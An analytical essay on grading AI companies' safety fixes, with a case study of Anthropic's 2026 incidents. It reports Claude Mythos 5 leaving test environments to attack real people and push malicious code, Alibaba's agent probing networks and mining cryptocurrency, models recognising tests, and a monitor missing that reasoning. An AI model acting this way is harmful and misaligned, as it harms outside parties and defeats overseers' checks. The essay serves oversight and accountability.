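Suppose a company announces a fix and has no known failure in its next 20 releases. The simplest interpretation treats each release as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, *p*. The chance of 20 clean releases is then (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 14%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives 15%.

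| Clean releases in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Twenty clean releases are compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. Shorter runs are even weaker evidence. If the true failure rate is 10%, ten clean releases in a row will happen about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even if the developer has fixed nothing.

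A repeated failure is stronger evidence than a run of clean releases. Suppose a durable fix would cut the failure rate from 10% to 1% per release, a cosmetic one would leave it at 10%, and an outsider initially thinks the two are equally likely. The chance of ten clean releases would be 90% after a durable fix and 35% after a cosmetic one, so seeing ten clean releases would raise the probability that the fix is durable from 50% to 72%. If at least one of the ten releases failed, that probability would instead fall to 13%.

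Comparing the periods before and after a fix can also mislead, because outsiders usually start counting in response to a failure. The earlier period then contains at least one failure, so the later period will often look better by luck alone.

### Why AI releases are not repeated trials

These figures are generous to the company because AI releases break the assumptions behind them.

A low failure rate for past models may not apply to the next one, because greater ability creates new ways to fail. Twenty releases of a text-only chatbot without a failure, for example, are weak evidence about the first version that can edit photographs.

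*Exposure grows.* Suppose a fault appears once in every 10 million conversations. With 1 million conversations a month, the company would expect to see it about once every ten months. With 100 million, it would expect ten cases a month from the same model. Something similar can happen when a company releases a feature to all its users at once, as xAI did in December 2025.

Models from the same developer often share training data, filters and reviewers, so their results may not be independent. If 20 related releases amount to only four independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 14% to 53%. A shared weakness can also go unnoticed through all 20 releases until users find a prompt that exposes it in every one.

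A clean record is strongest as evidence of a durable fix when the releases are varied, many people use them, and some of those people are trying to break them. A year without reported failures is hardly any evidence if the product has few users.

### When a better company looks worse

Outsiders can count only the failures they know about. If they learn of only half, the upper bound after 20 apparently clean releases doubles to 28%. The share they learn about also tends to change after a reform, because good remediation often includes better monitoring and more open reporting. The invented figures below show how far this can distort a comparison.

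| | Actual failures in a year | Share found and published | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company before its reform | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| The same company afterwards | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| A silent competitor | 20 | 10% | 2 |

The company has halved its failures, but its public count has doubled and is now four times its competitor's.

Alibaba added to its own safety record by disclosing an incident. During a training run, its ROME agent probed internal networks and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency without instructions to do so. Alibaba's firewall caught this, and the company's researchers described it in a paper. The Future of Life Institute now lists it among the company's safety incidents. Another developer might have had the same experience, kept quiet and avoided an entry. Grading companies on raw incident counts would give them a reason to keep quiet. California's lawsuit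 already accuses OpenAI of leaving most of its incidents out of the public count.

A company can also abuse this argument by presenting every rise in reported failures as a sign of honesty. If detection has improved, the company itself should find most of the additional failures, and many should be minor. If safety has got worse, users, journalists and outside testers should be finding more serious failures too.

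### Better evidence than a count

Near misses, failures that a safeguard stopped before they did harm, are evidence that a fix works. If a release block catches two untested models in its first year, it is working and the company still needs it. If it has never caught anything, the mistake may not have recurred, or the block may be broken. Companies rarely publish near misses, although a yearly count with a sentence on each would reveal few secrets.

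Time to detection, from the start of a failure to when the company notices it, is a better indicator of monitoring than the number of failures. It should be recorded separately from the time the company then takes to act. OpenAI staff saw agents using the message board weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so their detection was much better than their response. Detection times can look misleadingly long just after a reform, because better monitoring may uncover faults that are a year old. It is fairer to measure only failures that began after the fix.

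The most direct way to check a repair is to try to reproduce the old failure in the new system. After X announced its curbs on Grok, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves or colleagues, fully clothed, and asked Grok to alter them. Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*, reports that Grok still produced sexualised images in private chats, even after the reporters warned it that the people shown did not consent. xAI's promise of January 15 covered only Grok's account on X, so xAI may have kept its promise as worded while the same abuse remained possible elsewhere. The reporters could run this test without xAI's cooperation and without waiting for another scandal.

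In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. This is harder to interpret than the earlier evidence, because failing to remove old images is a different fault from generating new ones. Repeating the Reuters test on the current image tool would show whether Grok still generates such images.

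A replay should vary the wording and the images, because a model can be trained to refuse only the exact requests that embarrassed its developer. Failures inside the company need a different kind of replay. To test xAI's May 2025 fix, someone with an ordinary employee's access would try to change Grok's live prompt without approval, then see whether the software stopped the change and how long it took anyone to notice the attempt.

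## Applying the criteria to a case, step by step

An outsider can apply the five criteria to an announced fix in five steps.

1. *State the failure and its cause*, and note who identified the cause and when. If the company later changes its explanation, keep both versions.
2. *List each promised change with its date*, in the company's own words where possible.
3. *Write down what would show that the company kept or broke each promise.* Doing this before looking at the evidence makes it harder to accept whatever the company happens to have published.
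4. *Grade each criterion* as met, partly met, failed or not yet knowable, and write out the strongest case for a different grade.
5. *Set a date to look again*, preferably tied to an event such as the next system card.

A grade of "failed" requires evidence that the company broke its promise, or that something the criterion requires does not exist. Suppose the developer that missed its biological weapons test says it has installed a release block but shows it to nobody. Its grade for changing its internal processes is then "not yet knowable". If it ships another untested model, the grade becomes "failed". Merging the two grades would be unfair to a company whose fix is three weeks old, and readers could not tell whether a company had broken its promise or had not yet shown that it kept it.

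A company could keep the milder grade forever by publishing nothing. An outsider who assigns that grade should therefore state what evidence is missing, who holds it, and when it could reasonably appear. If that date passes and the company could have released the evidence, the grade stays the same, but the outsider should record that the company withheld it.

### Two existing instruments

US prosecutors already assess how companies respond to their own misconduct. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) sets out three questions for them: whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and power to work, and whether it works in practice. Under the last question, prosecutors ask whether the company found the root cause of the misconduct, whether it missed earlier warnings, and what it has changed since. They look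 at the programme both at the time of the offence and when they decide on charges, so a company can earn credit for repairs made in between. They also accept that misconduct alone does not prove a programme ineffective.

These questions cover changed internal processes well, and prosecutors also ask whether a company keeps testing and revising its programme. They are less useful for judging binding authority. Prosecutors ask whether compliance staff are independent enough from managers and can reach the board, but the board itself can still drop a fix. Prosecutors usually stop looking once they have settled or closed the case, unless the settlement adds a monitor or a reporting period, so they may never see a later revision. Answering most of the questions also requires internal records.

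In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments, based only on what each company had publicly disclosed. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple, had made the commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting publicly on what models can do, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

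A company that scores zero here may still guard its weights well and say little about it. The rubric counts silence as failure, which is reasonable for a study of accountability but too crude for judging a repair. It also scores standing promises at a single point in time, so a company that broke a promise, found the cause and fixed it could score the same as one that published a good policy and never followed it. The study's great advantage is that an outsider can repeat it and apply the same questions to every company. The five steps take their reliance on dated public evidence from this study and their interest in causes from the prosecutors.

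### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic's response to four incidents in 2026 is a good case for the procedure because the company published so much about it. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January. The tests came from one outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

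Separately, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on August 4 that models had acted against real people and organisations during its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 such runs out of 43 for Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the worst incidents in both groups. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, but no longer does so by default.

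Anthropic has given two explanations of the cause. In July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that everything they reached was part of a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thought the models had been reckless in pursuing their task, and that their reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an outside commentary, is mainly about this contradiction.

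The failure therefore has two causes, weak containment and a tendency in the models, and a fix has to deal with both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed most of the containment measures on August 31. The September assessment, which XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) dates to September 9, added more about training and testing. The table lists the changes that matter most.

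| Date | Change promised or reported | What would show Anthropic kept it | What would show Anthropic broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Publish a redacted transcript of the worst incident within a week | A public copy dated by August 6 | A later date, or no copy |
| August 31 | Software that blocks a model's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person | The live system holds when outsiders attack it | A later test reaches outside systems unnoticed |
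| August 31 | Partners keep tests off the internet by default and check this before each one | Partners' records, open to an assessor | A partner runs an unchecked test |
| August 31 | Controls to stop staff accidentally running agents with weaker protections | An assessor tries to start such an agent and cannot | Staff start one by mistake |
| September 9 | New tests, before release, for the behaviour behind the incidents | Results in each new system card | A card that omits them without explanation |
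| September 9 | No more trading alignment training for usability in more powerful models | Training records, open to an assessor | Records of another such trade |

Only the transcript had a firm deadline. In September Anthropic wrote that it was releasing the transcript, which suggests it came about a month late, unless an earlier copy had gone out in August. The delay did little harm, but it would be easy to miss without a dated list.

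### Grading the response

Anthropic has partly met the criterion of changed internal processes. Its containment work is strong. The company had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as its one layer of defence, and it now has software that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs. Partners are also supposed to confirm that each challenge has a solution and to tell the model plainly what is off limits. Both steps address the conditions behind the incidents, because an agent that cannot finish its task in the intended way often looks for another way.

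AISI's experiments give some idea of how much a plain instruction helps. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person it was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction therefore had much more effect than evidence about the situation, but it did not always work. The same instruction might carry more weight in a prompt than it did in a summary.

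The repair to the models is harder to judge. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it found a contributing mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released that one, although alignment tests showed a small regression. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now uses more exercises of this kind.

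Newer models also behave better in tests. In Anthropic's recreation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues found a larger gap across 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of samples, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of samples. AISI therefore could not say whether the models had improved or had become better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum points out that Anthropic gives more credit to training.

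The best argument for a full "met" is that Anthropic believes isolation alone would have prevented its four incidents, and that two organisations using different tests both found large improvements.

The grade is lower for two reasons. First, Anthropic does not know why Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so it cannot be sure that it has removed the cause. Second, one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would probably have missed the worst incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, which led it to classify the situation as not real, and about 50% when Anthropic hid the reasoning. Anthropic promised to fix this soon and is running an extra monitor in the meantime.

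The measures fail on binding authority. In its August post, Anthropic names nobody who could make it keep them if its managers wanted to drop them. This matters because Anthropic put usability ahead of a safety result when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5, and it has described no one with the power to insist on the other version. It now says that it "won't accept this sort of compromise" in more powerful models, but Anthropic itself would judge whether it had kept to that.

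The criterion is arguably "partly met", because Anthropic can refuse to give unreleased models to partners that do not follow its rules, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. But Anthropic's managers can relax the rules for partners, and a review does not oblige the company to change anything. Anthropic may also have unpublished internal rules, but managers could probably repeal those too, whereas a contract, law or settlement that bound them would normally leave a public trace. After the AISI disclosures, The Record reported that such incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards, but no known legal order yet holds Anthropic to its August list.

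The criterion of independent verification is partly met. AISI found its incident itself, had full access to the models' reasoning, and published a less favorable assessment of the newer models than Anthropic did. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR to investigate its own four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. These are better terms than METR had for its six days at OpenAI. In October, Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported a wider arrangement for safety reviews, so Anthropic has begun to act on its pledge of embedded evaluators.

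Someone arguing for "met" could add that METR has criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence against "met" concerns control.

- Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.
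- It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the material could help competitors.
- It released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, reportedly for the first time, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. AISI did include the model in its later study.

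The grade is lower mainly because METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents, and no outsider has reported attacking the new containment software.

It is too early to judge sustained updating. Anthropic has kept working on the problem since July. It widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, corrected its diagnosis and tested two newer models for the same behaviour. This is a fair argument for "partly met", but it all happened while journalists, AISI and METR were watching, and the criterion concerns how a company acts without such scrutiny. An earlier reform also gives some reason for caution. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. But human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long.

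Survival through later policy revisions is not yet knowable either, because the promises are in blog posts and no revision has tested them. The Responsible Scaling Policy in force in early December dates from July 8, before the incidents came to light. Anthropic can drop a promise in a blog post without an entry in its change log. That is a real weakness, and a critic could cite it to argue for "failed", but it belongs under binding authority. The one change in wording so far is an improvement. In August Anthropic had "asked" partners to commit to its practices, and in September it described them as requirements that partners must meet.

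The end of February 2027 is a sensible date to look again. METR should have reported by then, and Anthropic's policy requires another Risk Report within six months of the August one. An outsider could also check every system card published since September for the new tests. Judging whether the changes survive will take longer, until Anthropic next rewrites its policy.

### The earlier cases on the same scale

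The table grades each fix as the public record stood in early December 2026. "Unknown" is short for "not yet knowable".

| Fix | Changed processes | Binding authority | Independent verification | Sustained updating | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sycophancy, 2025 | Partly: launch rule used, training fix unexplained | Partly: safety committee could block a launch | Failed: no known outside check before the states' subpoena | Unknown: no comparable scores across releases | Unknown: no later text to compare |
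| OpenAI, Hugging Face plan, 2026 | Partly: strong containment, unfinished escalation rules | Partly: committee can demand safeguards | Partly: assessors cover some measures | Unknown: too recent | Unknown: framework update pending |
| OpenAI, safety committee, 2024–25 | Unknown: details of its delays are secret | Partly: can halt releases, but notice is enough to weaken it | Partly: attorney general has access, public has little | Unknown: no published record of reviews | Met: 2025 terms strengthened its powers |
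| Google, model cards, 2025 | Met: cards ready by launch day | Partly: state law covers frontier models only | Met: anyone can check publication | Partly: steady record, coverage unmeasured | Unknown: promise of regular risk reports untraced |
| Anthropic, testing shortfalls, 2024 | Partly: two of four responses loosened the rule | Failed: company can rewrite its own policy | Unknown: outside reviews may stay private | Partly: still clarifies ambiguous wording | Partly: four of seven clauses weakened or deleted |
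| xAI, Grok's prompts, 2025 | Partly: controlled edits, required no testing | Failed: no known enforcer | Partly: public copy was incomplete | Failed: updates stopped after seven months | Unknown: no later text to compare |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Partly: strong containment, cause in the models unclear | Failed: no known enforcer | Partly: AISI has reported, METR has not | Unknown: too recent | Unknown: no revision yet |

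Google's row looks best partly because publishing on time is the easiest of these promises, so the rows do not rank the companies.

### Whether a strong grade can offset a weak one

Giving the most weight to binding authority and independent verification is a more careful proposal than averaging the grades. The theory is that these two protect the other criteria. If outsiders can see a lapse and someone can order the company to correct it, a poor process, a neglected test or a weakened rule should not last long.

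The theory is right that detection and enforcement work together, which is a reason not to average them. If assessors notice 90% of a company's lapses but the company has to correct only 10% of those, it corrects 9% of its lapses. If both figures were 50%, it would correct 25%, almost three times as many, although the average is 50% in both cases. Grok's public prompts gave outsiders something to check but no power to stop a change, while California's attorney general had the power to sue OpenAI but, by his own account, lacked information.

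Authority and verification cannot make up for a wrong diagnosis, though. If a regulator had ordered Anthropic to do exactly what it promised on July 30, and inspectors had confirmed every item, Anthropic would have had better monitoring and more carefully checked partners. Everyone involved would have reported success, but the models' tendencies would have hardly changed, because the July post had only a sentence about further training.

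Outside checking can still improve a diagnosis indirectly, by making the company look harder before the reviewer finds anything. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR, after its own first search had missed the relevant ones.

A strong process can sometimes compensate for weak authority. Nelson's jig kept working without an inspector because it was easy to keep in place and nobody gained from removing it. Google's model cards are a fairly similar case, since they were appearing on launch day months before California's law took effect. Containment software is different because it can slow research and is easy to switch off. A good process compensates less for missing authority the more burdensome a fix is to keep and the easier it is to undo.

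The grades are therefore best kept separate, not combined into a single score. If a repair fails on changed processes, the safeguards measured by the other criteria protect little of value. If the process is good, the weaker of the grades for authority and verification is usually the better guide to whether it will last.

### Whether the method punishes disclosure

Most of the evidence against Anthropic in this case came from Anthropic itself, which published the monitor's 1% detection rate, the training mistake and the explanation it later withdrew. The two organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A company that had said nothing might have had no case to grade, and one that disclosed an incident without details would have been marked "unknown" on several criteria. A safety team could reasonably conclude that candour counts against the company.

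The objection is partly right. Scoring silence as zero, as the White House study does, is the obvious remedy, but it also encourages companies to publish documents just to raise their scores.

Keeping "not yet knowable" as a separate grade deals with part of the problem, provided nobody reads it as a pass. A customer or official deciding whether to rely on a fix should treat an unknown as a reason to withhold trust until evidence arrives. A company then gains nothing by staying silent and can improve its grade by disclosing, which is often the only way to reach "met" or "partly met". AISI and Anthropic shared findings throughout their work on the Mythos 5 incident, and without that cooperation Anthropic's grade for verification would be lower.

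The grades also depend on the response, not the number of incidents. Anthropic's fourth incident did not lower any of them, and finding it counted slightly in the company's favour under sustained updating. The admission about training counted against Anthropic, but mainly because nobody had the power to prevent a repeat. Anthropic could improve that grade without disclosing less, for example by giving an outside body a say before it trades alignment training for usability again.

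The grading is still somewhat unfair to a company that discloses, because a journalist can quote a "failed" in a headline more easily than an "unknown", and the company's lawyers will notice this. The best protection is to grade silent competitors at the same time, with the same questions, and to print their unknowns beside the disclosing company's failures. In July Anthropic urged other developers to search their own test runs. An outsider can reasonably ask each of them whether it has done so, how many runs it covered and what it found.
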